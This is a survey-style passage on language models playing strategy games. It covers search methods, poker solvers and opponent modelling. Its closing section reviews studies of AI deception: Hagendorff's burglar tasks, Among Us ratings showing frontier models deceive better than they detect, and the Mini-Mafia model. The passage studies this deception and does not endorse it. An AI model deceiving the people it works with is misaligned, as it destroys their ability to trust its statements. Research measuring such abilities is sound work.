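In a game, one wrong prediction can make the scores for a whole branch of the search tree wrong. For example, the losing Nim move from GTBench left piles of 3, 1 and 7, but a search might predict that the last pile has 2 instead of 7. Whoever has to move with piles of 3, 1 and 2 loses against good play, so the search will tend to find wins for the player who made the move and give that losing move a high score. More simulations don't correct the mistake, because they all start from the wrong piles.

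### GameBench

In *GAMEBENCH*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested RAP against opponents in nine board, card and social games. They picked games without published strategy guides or dedicated strategy forums, so that the models' training data would be less likely to include good advice. GPT-4 had still learned the games and their rules. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (which the paper calls GPT-3) each played with direct prompting and with CoT. Only GPT-4 used RAP, because GPT-3.5 refused to predict game states or other players' behaviour.

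At each step in GameBench's version of RAP, the model lists its available actions, picks one, judges whether it is good, guesses what the other players will do, and predicts what it will observe next and whether it will eventually win. If the action list, the guess about the other players and the predicted observation are each right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right 73% of the time for one step and 53% of the time for two steps in a row. An ordinary game program looks for the opponent's best reply, but this search relies on the model's guess, so a move can look good even if it works only against the guessed reply.

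Search and planning are expensive to run. Costarelli and colleagues estimate that chain-of-thought prompting costs about twice as much as direct prompting, while Reasoning via Planning (RAP) multiplies the cost of direct prompting by the search depth, the number of actions per state and six. With ten actions per state and a depth of two, RAP would cost 120 times as much as direct prompting.

The overall ratings come from a Bradley-Terry model on a logarithmic scale:

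| Player | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1.76 |
| GPT-4, CoT | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, CoT | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, RAP | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, direct prompting | −0.48 |
| Random moves | −0.50 |
| GPT-4, direct prompting | −0.89 |

The gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 with CoT and GPT-4 with direct prompting means the CoT version should win about 74% of their matches. The gap between CoT and RAP is only 0.26, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, and which of the two ranks higher varies by game. In the table below, the average score is the share of available points that GPT-4 earned, and a dash means the paper reports no score.

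| Game | Rating, direct | Rating, CoT | Rating, RAP | Average score, CoT | Average score, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air, Land and Sea | −7.38 | 2.13 | 1.41 | 0.81 | – |
| Arctic Scavengers | −0.12 | 0.27 | −1.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Are You the Traitor? | −2.73 | −0.19 | 2.94 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Codenames | −0.65 | 2.41 | 1.26 | 1.00 | – |
| Hive | −1.31 | −1.13 | −0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pit | −4.42 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | – |
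| Santorini | −0.08 | −0.53 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Two Rooms and a Boom | 0.62 | 1.22 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Sea Battle | −1.40 | 0.62 | −0.37 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

RAP is rated above CoT in four games, below it in four and level with it in one. Its largest lead is in Are You the Traitor?, where players talk to work out who is on which team, and it also does well in Two Rooms and a Boom, the other hidden-role game. One possible reason is that RAP prompts the model to predict what the other players will do, and CoT doesn't. If so, the gain would come from thinking about the other players and might not require search.

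RAP's deficit in Air, Land and Sea, a card game about controlling three theatres of war, is harder to interpret because RAP has a rating of 1.41 there but no reported score. RAP also has ratings but no scores in Codenames and Pit. The score table may omit some of these matches, since it also lacks scores for three human matches of Codenames that the text describes. But the human also has ratings of 1.92 in Are You the Traitor? and 1.70 in Two Rooms and a Boom, despite being told not to play either game. At least some of the ratings by game therefore seem to be based on no matches. Sea Battle and Arctic Scavengers are better examples of CoT beating RAP, because both methods have scores there.

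RAP averaged 0.62 over all games and CoT 0.60, although CoT had the higher rating. Neither the averages nor the ratings establish which method is better, because Costarelli and colleagues recorded few RAP matches, did not give every player the same mix of opponents, and limited RAP to a search depth of two to save money. They suggest that RAP was rated below CoT either because its prediction errors compounded or because the search was too shallow, but they tested neither explanation.

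The human baseline is also limited. It comes from one co-creator of the benchmark, joined by a friend for Codenames. They played as many matches as they wanted and stopped playing against RAP after the first few.

The July 2024 version of the paper also contradicts itself in several places:

| What the text reports | What the tables show |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's overall rating is low mostly because it lost every match of Sea Battle | It averaged 0.20 in Sea Battle and 0.00 in Air, Land and Sea |
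| CoT makes GPT-4 worse only in Codenames | CoT improves its rating in Codenames and lowers it only in Santorini |
| CoT makes GPT-3.5 worse in Santorini and Sea Battle | CoT improves its rating in both and lowers it in Air, Land and Sea, Hive, and Two Rooms and a Boom |
| RAP beats CoT in Sea Battle | CoT is ahead there, by 0.62 to −0.37 |
| The human lost only two matches, both of Codenames | The human averaged 0.43 in Santorini and 0.78 in Sea Battle |

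The description of Sea Battle is a much better fit for Air, Land and Sea, where GPT-4's rating is −7.38. The exact number means little because Bradley-Terry ratings are unreliable for a player who has lost every match. GameBench supports the claim that GPT-4 played these games badly with direct prompting and better with either method, but it is too small and inconsistent to show which games suit RAP.

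### Proposing moves and judging them

A search needs good candidate moves and a way to choose among them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, separated these two jobs in Tree of Thoughts (ToT). They call the part that proposes steps the generator and the part that chooses among them the discriminator. In each experiment, a language model did one job and a simulated stand-in with a fixed accuracy did the other.

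Chen and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts (ToT) on Game of 24, where Yao and colleagues had reported a large gain with GPT-4, and on Knights and Knaves, where the solver has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. In Game of 24, ToT with a strong generator solved 33.7%, against 3.5% for the baseline, but with a weak generator it brought no gain. In Knights and Knaves, ToT often did worse than chain of thought and beat it only when the discriminator was highly accurate. Chen and colleagues put the difference down to the size of the search, since the first step in Game of 24 has 48 options, while a Knights and Knaves puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers.

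Larger models were much better generators but barely differed from smaller ones as discriminators. In Knights and Knaves, just over half the steps that Llama-3.1-8B proposed were good, about the same as random guessing, and the share rose with model size. In Game of 24, replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion one as the discriminator barely changed the result.

Chen and colleagues' finding is compatible with *When Is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024), although that study seems to reach the opposite conclusion. As they describe it, the study found that tree search needs a discriminator with at least 90% accuracy to beat re-ranking complete answers. It tested only one generator, a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ToT's success rose steadily as they made the simulated discriminator more accurate, so an accurate discriminator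 clearly matters, but using a larger model wasn't an effective way to get one.

This may help explain why ToT didn't make models play well in GTBench. A board game comes with a list of legal moves, so proposing candidates is easy and the difficulty is mostly in judging them. Larger models were little better at judging candidates in these puzzles, and judging a game move is harder still because its value depends on the opponent's reply. This explanation is an extrapolation, though, because neither puzzle has an opponent.

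### Search with a reliable model of the game

If RAP fails because its predicted states are wrong, search should improve play when the predictor is more accurate. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built such a predictor by training a 2.7-billion-parameter model only on game data. It uses the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models, but it cannot hold a conversation. Given a position and a move, it writes out the new position, lists the best legal moves and estimates the chance of winning with each one. For chess, it learned to make these estimates from evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

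The model's predicted positions were correct practically every time on chess puzzles and 99.6% of the time on random boards that would never arise in normal play. At 99.6% accuracy per step, ten predictions in a row are all correct about 96% of the time, compared with 35% of the time at 90% accuracy per step.

The model played better with more search. The table shows Elo ratings by the number of simulations per move. The two columns use different scales, so their ratings cannot be compared.

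| Simulations per move | Chess | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 98 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 342 |
| 250 | 3,088 | 428 |
| 500 | 3,131 | 445 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 499 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | – |

The chess ratings are estimates, and Schultz and colleagues caution that the searching versions are too slow for the fast games the scale is based on. Part of the first jump in Connect Four may come from a change in the method of converting the model's win estimates into scores. Still, play improved at every step in both games.

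The search can still miss errors in the positions the model produces. When the model's output breaks the required format, the search gives that state a value of minus infinity and avoids it. Schultz and colleagues say this makes the search robust to hallucinations, but the check doesn't catch a properly formatted position with a knight on the wrong square. The search is reliable mainly because such errors are rare.

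Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out a search tree in a single response. This "internal search" got stronger as they allowed wider and deeper trees. In one position, the model at first preferred a queen move, then found the only winning move after looking one step further. Internal search resembles CoT, except that the model had learned what to examine and how to pass the results back from correctly worked search trees.

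Few tasks offer such training data. The four games in the study (chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex) have no hidden information, and each has strong engines that can label positions. A less demanding option is to have a language model write the rules as a program and run ordinary tree search on it, as Google DeepMind researchers do in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). Given a description of the game and some sample play, the model writes Python functions that list the legal moves, apply a move and detect the end of the game. The search plays better than the same kind of model does when asked for moves directly.

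Code has the advantage of giving the same result every time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that people can inspect code, replay it and verify it separately from the language model. Unlike an error in RAP's predictions, which may appear in one branch and not the next, an error in code remains until someone fixes it.

The error can be hard to find, however. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduces the gain from code and search in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, then examines the usual test of such code, which compares its predictions with the real game over randomly played matches. Code that passes this test may still not be good enough to play with, because leaving out a rule that rarely comes up in random play has almost no effect on the code's accuracy, but a competent opponent may use that rule.

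Games with hidden cards need one more function, which *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes as taking what a player has seen and sampling a complete history that fits. A variant of Monte Carlo tree search can then plan over many sampled deals. But a function can fit the observations and still sample deals with the wrong probabilities. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player holds the Queen and passes, and the second player bets. If the second player bluffs at the correct rate, a bet means a King three times in four. A function that deals the King and the Jack equally often also fits what the first player has seen. A search using this function would always call, because calling would appear to break even, when it actually loses one chip on average, the same as folding.

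### Poker agents with solvers and expert rules

Full-scale poker tests the same idea, because strong programs already exist for it. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The models had no tools, and all of them lost. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), about twice what a player loses by folding whenever possible. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. Strong professionals win about 5 per 100 hands against their usual opponents.

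Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got about 2% of its own hands wrong, usually by mistaking whether its two cards shared a suit, and carried the error through the rest of the hand. RAP has the same weakness, because an error in one state carries over to everything after it.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPoker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that calls a solver based on counterfactual regret minimisation. Such a program plays against itself many times and tracks each action's regret, which measures how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play in the same situation. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often, so that its average play approaches equilibrium. The model sends one query and gets back the recommended action along with figures such as its chance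 of winning the hand. It learned to do this by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for matching the solver's action.

Dai and colleagues also trained the same model on expert-style reasoning and solver-based rewards, but did not let this version call the solver during play. The table shows chips won or lost over 100 games of Limit Texas Hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed.

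| Qwen2.5-7B | Average against four conventional programs | Against the strongest, DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −121.6 | −101.0 |
| Trained, no solver during play | −77.6 | −70.2 |
| ToolPoker | +45.0 | −5.0 |

Dai and colleagues attribute the small loss against DeepCFR to occasional errors in calling the solver. Luck could explain the loss equally well, since a single game can swing by up to 99 chips, although replaying the same deals with the seats swapped removes some of the luck.

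The middle row is the most informative about reasoning. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2. In Leduc Hold'em, a much smaller poker game, training on the solver's actions and rewards raised the score for using game-theoretic principles from 0.95 to 1.93, close to the professional reference of 2. The score for getting facts right, such as the strength of a hand, rose only from 0.86 to 1.06, and the model still lost to all four conventional programs. ToolPoker plays well, but the solver chooses its moves. Its results are therefore evidence that the model can use a solver and explain the answer, but not that it can work out a good bluffing rate itself.

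Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, took a different route, with no solver running during play. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, classifies the situation, retrieves advice written by poker experts, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions. The language model picks one. The experts drew on solver-based theory when they wrote the advice, so solvers still contributed indirectly. These are the results against GTO Wizard AI in big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors:

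| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| PokerSkill's rules with no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The rules alone, always taking the first action they allow, did as well as GPT-5.5 did alone, and the combination did better than either. For GPT-5.5 the improvement over the rules is 7.5, more than two and a half times its standard error, so the model probably does contribute something. The evidence is weaker for the Claude models. Opus 4.6 beats the rules by about one and a half standard errors, and Opus 4.7 by less than one. Even Opus 4.7's improvement over its own ordinary prompt could be chance. (For Opus 4.6 with an ordinary prompt, Provost and colleagues report a margin of ±8.6, about twice the one Li and colleagues give for the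 same result.)

All these results against GTO Wizard AI probably understate how badly the models play, because the program doesn't adjust to its opponents. It profits when a model makes a move that should never be made, but it doesn't exploit a model that makes reasonable moves too often or too rarely. For example, before the shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 re-raised only when it held one of the very best hands. An opponent who noticed could fold to every such re-raise, so GPT-5.3 would win very little with its strongest hands.

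## Prompts that make a model predict its opponent

Some prompts try to make a model notice and exploit an opponent's habits, such as GPT-5.3's predictable re-raises. Before choosing a move, the model states what the other player believes or is about to do, then picks its best reply. Hu and colleagues call this kind of planning the core challenge of strategy games. This approach can fail because the model predicts wrongly or because it ignores a correct prediction.

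### The guessing game, level by level

In one well-known guessing game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 0.8 times the average wins. Under level-k reasoning, each level is the best reply to the level below (leaving aside the player's own effect on the average):

| Level | Expects the others to choose | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No expectation | At random, 50 on average |
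| 1 | 50 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.8 × 32 = 25.6 |

Further steps of reasoning lead down to 1, the equilibrium. But a low number wins only if the others also choose low numbers. Suppose that three opponents choose 50 and one chooses 40. If a level-2 player chooses 32, the average is 44.4 and the target is 35.5, so the level-2 player wins because 32 is closer to the target than 40 is. If a level-3 player chooses 26 instead, the target is 34.6 and the player who chose 40 wins.

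When all four opponents choose 50, a wider range of numbers wins, from 21 to 49, and even the level-3 player's choice falls within it. A player does best by thinking one step ahead of the others, and how much it hurts to think further ahead depends on how their choices are spread.

### Simulating each opponent separately

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built these levels into a scaffold. For each opponent, the code opens a separate session with the model, supplies that player's past choices and asks for the next one. In a final session, the model receives all the predictions and chooses a move. Zhang and colleagues call this K = 2, because their K = 1 involves no prediction. At K = 3, each simulated opponent first predicts every other player's move in the same way. With five players, the procedure as written takes 5 calls to the model per move at K = 2 and 21 at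 K = 3.

In the main experiments, one GPT-4 player used one method and its GPT-4 opponents all used another. They played the guessing game, the negotiation game from GTBench, and a survival auction in which five residents of a town in drought bid each day for a single ration of water. Residents who go without water lose health faster each day. The results below are averages over seven kinds of opponent.

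| Method | Guessing game, rounds won | Auction, days survived out of 10 | Negotiations won | Tokens per guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 16% | 6.5 | 39% | 14,900 |
| CoT | 42% | 7.4 | 54% | 25,100 |
| Reflexion | 24% | 4.8 | 52% | 40,700 |
| Self-Refine (draft, criticism, revision) | 37% | 7.7 | 54% | 152,400 |
| Prediction and move in one prompt | 40% | 6.2 | 54% | 32,100 |
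| K-Level Reasoning, K = 2 | 65% | 9.0 | 59% | 124,900 |

(The paper's main table gives 0.32 as the CoT average for the guessing game, but its own rows average 0.42, the figure it prints elsewhere. Tied players all count as winners, so the win rates can be well above one in five.)

Asking for a prediction in the same prompt as the move did no better than CoT, and in the auction it did worse than direct prompting. K-Level Reasoning helped because its predictions were better. Zhang and colleagues found that, from the first round on, they were closer to the true average than the single-prompt predictions, and that they were highly accurate by the second half of the game. Reflexion probably did badly because a lesson from one round of the guessing game is out of date by the next, when everyone has moved to a lower number.

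K-Level Reasoning's lead over CoT must come mostly from later rounds, when the separate sessions have past choices to use, since it does not seem to come from thinking more steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues measure depth as log<sub>0.8</sub>(choice/50), which gives 1 for a choice of 40 and 2 for a choice of 32. In the first round, with no past choices to use, GPT-4 reached a depth of 1.18 with K-Level Reasoning at K = 2 and 1.25 with CoT.

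At K = 3 the first-round depth was 1.89, close to the 1.91 of newspaper readers who had played a similar game with a factor of two-thirds. Zhang and colleagues take this as strong evidence of beliefs about beliefs. But at K = 3 the code makes the model predict twice before it chooses, so the scaffold should produce a depth of about 2.

In the guessing game, raising K from 2 to 3 lowered the win rate against direct prompting from 82% to 77% and raised it against K = 2 opponents from 52% to 60%. Both changes fit the game's arithmetic, but with 100 rounds per pairing they could be due to chance. In the auction, the extra level made no difference against direct prompting, but the model survived a day and a half longer against K = 2 opponents.

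The scaffold helped stronger models more when they played against opponents that followed simple programmed rules. It raised the average win rate from 13% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama, from 18% to 35% for GPT-3.5 and from 26% to 65% for GPT-4. In SOTOPIA, a set of role-played conversations that GPT-4 graded, Llama 3.1 70B improved clearly, but GPT-4o's improvement was not statistically significant.

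The scaffold also changed behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply is the same whatever the opponent does. In ten games between players at K = 1, both always cooperated, and in ten games at K = 3, both always betrayed. Zhang and colleagues describe the second result as stronger rationality, although it left both players worse off than mutual cooperation would have.

### Predictions that the model ignores

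Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, studied a case in which GPT-4 could predict its partner's choices but did not use the prediction. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Each gets nothing if they go to different places. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. GPT-4 played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated in this way, but kept choosing its own favourite.

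Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, and it predicted the pattern correctly from round 5 onwards. When it was shown the same game as an outside observer, it did so from round 3. But it started taking turns only when they asked it to predict the program's move before choosing its own, and this began in round 6.

*Position* (2024), which argues that tests of language models' ability to understand other minds are broken, uses payoffs of 10 for a player's favourite option and 7 for the other. Over ten rounds with a partner who alternates perfectly, a player who always chooses their favourite earns 50 points, while one who takes turns earns 85. The prompt in *Position* also links prediction and move more explicitly, because it includes the model's own prediction and the question of which option is best given that prediction.

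Akata and colleagues' result comes from a short game at temperature 0, with at most five rounds of successful turn-taking. Without the prediction prompt, GPT-4 answered with a single token, so part of the improvement may come from having any intermediate step. The difficulty of coordinating also varies by model. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet approached near-perfect coordination by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

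Akata and colleagues changed what GPT-4 knew about its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner betrayed once and then cooperated in every later round, but GPT-4 never cooperated again. When they then told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the partner would do, it betrayed in every round, which earned it the most points. When they said only that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round 3.

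### Beliefs about beliefs in poker

A bluff works by changing what the opponent believes, so a poker player also has to consider how their own moves look to the opponent. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for this kind of reasoning in *Suspicion-Agent* and tested them with GPT-4 in Leduc Hold'em. The deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player holds one card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting.

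The scaffold takes GPT-4 through these steps:

1. Turn the raw state of the game into sentences.
2. Read the record of earlier games and describe how this opponent tends to play with each card.
3. Estimate the probability of each card the opponent could hold now.
4. Propose several plans, predict the opponent's response to each, estimate the chance of winning, and choose a plan.

This gives GPT-4 first-order beliefs, which are about the opponent's cards and habits. For second-order beliefs, step 2 also requires GPT-4 to infer what the opponent has probably concluded about GPT-4's habits and when GPT-4's moves are likely to influence the opponent.

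Guo and colleagues compared the versions over 100 games against each program. Against DMC, which learned by playing itself, GPT-4 lost 72 chips without beliefs, lost 26 with first-order beliefs and won 24 with second-order beliefs. Against CFR+, which plays close to equilibrium, its loss fell from 89 chips without beliefs to 22 with second-order beliefs. A single game can swing by up to 14 chips, so the results of 24 and −22 could easily be luck, but the improvements of 96 and 67 chips are less likely to be.

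GPT-4's play also changed. Without beliefs it mostly checked and called, with first-order beliefs it folded more, and with second-order beliefs it raised the most. Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was exploiting its opponents' habits. But raising more may simply be better against these programs. An experiment that just told GPT-4 to raise more often would separate the two explanations.

Exploiting an opponent's habits can win far more chips than equilibrium play. CFR+, which approximates an equilibrium strategy, won 44 chips in total from DMC and two other trained programs, while Suspicion-Agent won 211 from the same three. Most of Suspicion-Agent's winnings came from one of the three, NFSP, which always called.

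Suspicion-Agent had help that poker players rarely get, because it saw the opponent's card after every game. In a smaller test of 50 games per opponent, hiding these cards increased its loss to CFR+ from 16 chips to 45 and halved its winnings from DMC from 36 to 18. (Guo and colleagues write that it earned more from DMC without the cards, which contradicts their own table.)

### Beliefs kept in code

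Suspicion-Agent has GPT-4 infer the opponent's habits from a long record each time. In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved that inference into ordinary code. They report that a language model's estimated probability of an opponent's next move could range from 10% to 90% in the same Leduc situation.

SAGE starts with a list of six playing styles for each game. In Leduc, these include the "Maniac", who always bets or raises, the "Nit", who plays only Kings, and the equilibrium player. All styles are equally likely at first. After every game, the code compares the opponent's visible actions with the typical pattern of each style and updates two sets of probabilities, one from all games so far and one from the last ten. The probability that the model sees for style *z* is

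$$b(z) = 0.85\,b_{\text{all}}(z) + 0.15\,b_{\text{recent}}(z)$$

If the full record puts a style at 60% and the last ten games put it at 10%, the prompt gives the model a combined figure of 52.5%. The prompt also includes precomputed equilibrium probabilities for each move and some possibilities the model may have overlooked in similar earlier games. The model then decides whether to depart from equilibrium.

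The tests used DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking switched off. It played Leduc, a small version of Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel, in which both players bid cards from 1 to 5 for prizes worth 1 to 5. The table shows the average payoff per game against the six styles. The ordinary prompt already asks for brief step-by-step reasoning.

| Player | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel | Tokens per Leduc game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
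| Ordinary prompt | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 1,823 |
| Opponent beliefs only | 0.93 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 3,863 |
| Equilibrium advice only | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.41 | 2,731 |
| Suspicion-Agent | 0.72 | 0.22 | 2.25 | 25,288 |
| SAGE | 1.14 | 0.49 | 2.74 | 4,568 |
| Equilibrium program, no language model | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.08 | – |

Beliefs alone clearly helped only in Goofspiel. The gain of 0.15 over 360 games in Leduc may be chance, since a single game can move 15 chips. In Liar's Dice, equilibrium advice alone accounts for almost two-thirds of SAGE's improvement over the ordinary prompt. Removing the beliefs from the full system lowered its score by 0.97 points per game in Goofspiel, but only 0.13 in Leduc and 0.06 in Liar's Dice.

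Suspicion-Agent's prompts didn't help DeepSeek in Leduc, the game Guo and colleagues had used, although they took about 14 times as many tokens as the ordinary prompt. (Its Liar's Dice payoff is doubtful. The reported win rate of 72.7% implies a payoff of about 0.45 in a game worth one point, not 0.22.)

Chen and colleagues suggest that Goofspiel suits opponent modelling because its moves are the most straightforward. But Leduc offers no more options per turn, so the number of moves can't fully explain the difference. A more likely reason is that Goofspiel players see every bid and the prize it was for, whereas a Leduc player who folds may never reveal their card. All three games are tiny, and these results don't show that the method would work in a game with many more possible moves.

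SAGE also had an advantage because the opponents followed the same six styles that were on its list, so the correct style was always one of the options. When Chen and colleagues matched SAGE against ten other agents, it had a positive average payoff against five of them in Leduc, five in Liar's Dice and eight in Goofspiel. Three more pairings in Liar's Dice were exactly even.

### Wrong beliefs and changing opponents

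A little randomness in the opponents can remove most of the benefit. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests of the guessing game, four programmed opponents always chose the previous round's winning target. K-Level Reasoning won 75% of rounds against them, and no other method won more than 27%. When the programs added small random variations to the same rule, K-Level Reasoning won 18%, about the same as CoT at 15% and Reflexion at 19%.

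In Kuhn poker, acting on a wrong belief about the opponent loses chips. A player with the Queen who believes that the opponent never bluffs will fold to every bet. If the opponent actually bets every Jack, each fold loses one chip, whereas calling would break even on average. The opposite mistake also loses one extra chip, because calling an opponent who bets only with the King loses two chips instead of one.

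Misidentifying an opponent's style is sometimes harmless. In Leduc, SAGE often misidentified the Maniac as another loose and aggressive style, but still won heavily because the same replies work against both. In Liar's Dice, it consistently misidentified a cautious player, who rarely challenges, as a random one, and earned less as a result.

The model can also rely too heavily on a weak belief about its opponent. In one Leduc game, the most likely opponent style was the Nit at 17.6%, barely above the one in six that SAGE starts with. The model held a Jack, the weakest card, and the equilibrium advice was to check 99.3% of the time. It bluffed instead, reasoning that a Nit would fold. The bluff worked, although the model had almost no evidence that its opponent was a Nit.

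Chen and colleagues also had opponents change style mid-match. The table shows total payoffs before and after the change. "No recent window" is a version of SAGE whose beliefs do not give separate weight to recent games.

| Player | Leduc | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | +4, then +19 | +10, then +24 | +62, then +236 |
| SAGE, no recent window | −24, then +17 | +16, then +10 | +11, then +46 |
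| Ordinary prompt | −13, then +17 | +6, then −4 | +13, then +139 |
| Equilibrium program | −5, then +15 | +18, then +24 | +15, then +92 |

In Leduc, all four did about equally well after the change, so SAGE's higher total there is not evidence that it adapted better. In Liar's Dice, SAGE did no better after the change than the equilibrium program, which makes no predictions. SAGE was clearly ahead only in Goofspiel. The version without the recent window earned much less there than the ordinary prompt, which suggests that outdated beliefs can be worse than none. But that version was also far behind SAGE before the opponent changed, so outdated beliefs can't explain the whole difference.

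SAGE's worst result in any pairing was a loss of 2.97 chips per game in Leduc, or 178 over 60 games, against the same model given equilibrium advice but no opponent beliefs. SAGE consistently classified this opponent as a Maniac. Its usual plan against a Maniac is to check and then call suspected bluffs, which loses chips when the opponent has a good hand.

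## Producing and detecting deception in hidden-role games

Leduc players can mislead opponents only through their bets, while players in hidden-role games can also lie in conversation. Reasoning could make a model better at lying, at detecting other players' lies, or at both, so some researchers now score the two skills separately.

### Misleading a burglar in a single turn

Early tests of deception lasted one turn. In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) gave ten models short stories that each ended in a choice between two actions. In one story, a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive item. The model plays someone who wants to prevent the theft and has to point to one of the rooms. GPT-4 pointed to the room without the item in 98% of 240 variants and ChatGPT in 90%, while older models performed close to chance.

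In a harder version, a friend warns the model that the burglar expects a trick, so the model has to point to the correct room to make the burglar search the other one. In a parallel task, the model sticks a label on one of two boxes. Hagendorff ran both tasks with an ordinary prompt and with an added instruction to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge. The table shows the share of answers that counted as deceptive.

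| Harder task | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, CoT | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to a room | 11.7% | 70.0% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| Labelling a box | 62.1% | 72.9% | 3.3% | 3.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. ChatGPT scored near zero because it nearly always told the simple lie, which the burglar expected, and CoT did not change this. GPT-4 usually made the same mistake with the rooms unless it reasoned first.

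Better deception is only one possible explanation for GPT-4's jump from 12% to 70%. In the harder tasks, the answer that counts as deceptive is also the truthful one, so a model that told the burglar the truth would score 100%. A model that mixed up the rooms and then told the simple lie would also score 100%, and Hagendorff reports that models often lost track of which item was where. The added instruction also specified what to think about, so a plain "think step by step" might have raised the score less.

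*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects more broadly that the stories tell the model what everyone knows and give it a goal that only deception can achieve. A high score therefore shows that the model can choose an action to fit those facts, but not that it would come up with the aim of deceiving anyone. When Hagendorff removed the goal, GPT-4 and ChatGPT misled the other person in 17% of cases on average.

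### Separate scores for the two skills

In a game, the model has to work out for itself what the other players know. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early result from the murder game Hoodwinked, in which GPT-4 avoided being caught as the killer more often than smaller models did. This may be because GPT-4 told better lies, or just because it chose better moments to kill.

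In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play a text version of the game of that name. The prompts gave the rules and each player's objective but didn't tell anyone to lie, according to the project's post, also titled *Among Us*. The researchers rated deception and detection separately. Their deception rating, Deception Elo, has no upper limit, whereas a win rate can't exceed 100%.

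In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested 18 models, and their results suggest that frontier models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* summarises the finding similarly, saying that reasoning models often excel at deceiving but lag at detecting deception.

Ratings based on who wins Among Us can reflect skills other than deception and lie detection, though, because Impostors can win by killing out of sight and Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. In one experiment in *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used a Minecraft version of the game, Crewmates won 105 of 192 games, but only 7 of those wins came from voting out the Impostors. The other 98 came from completed tasks, so a Crewmate rating based on these games would be a poor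 measure of lie detection.

Costa and Vicente (2025) avoid this problem in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* with a game so small that only the talking matters. Mini-Mafia has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the first night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the surviving villager has to decide which of them is lying.

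Costa and Vicente describe the mafia's chance of winning, *p*, with one equation:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m - d)$$

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing what they know, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between *m* and *d*. If *d* is one point higher than *m*, the mafia wins 27% of games against a villager with *v* = 1 and 12% against one with *v* = 2. At *v* = 0, the villager is guessing and the mafia wins half the time.

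A villager with a high *v*, which Costa and Vicente call detection, responds strongly to whoever is more convincing. This helps only when the more convincing player is honest. If the mafioso is one point better than the detective, raising *v* from 1 to 2 raises the mafia's win rate from 73% to 88%.

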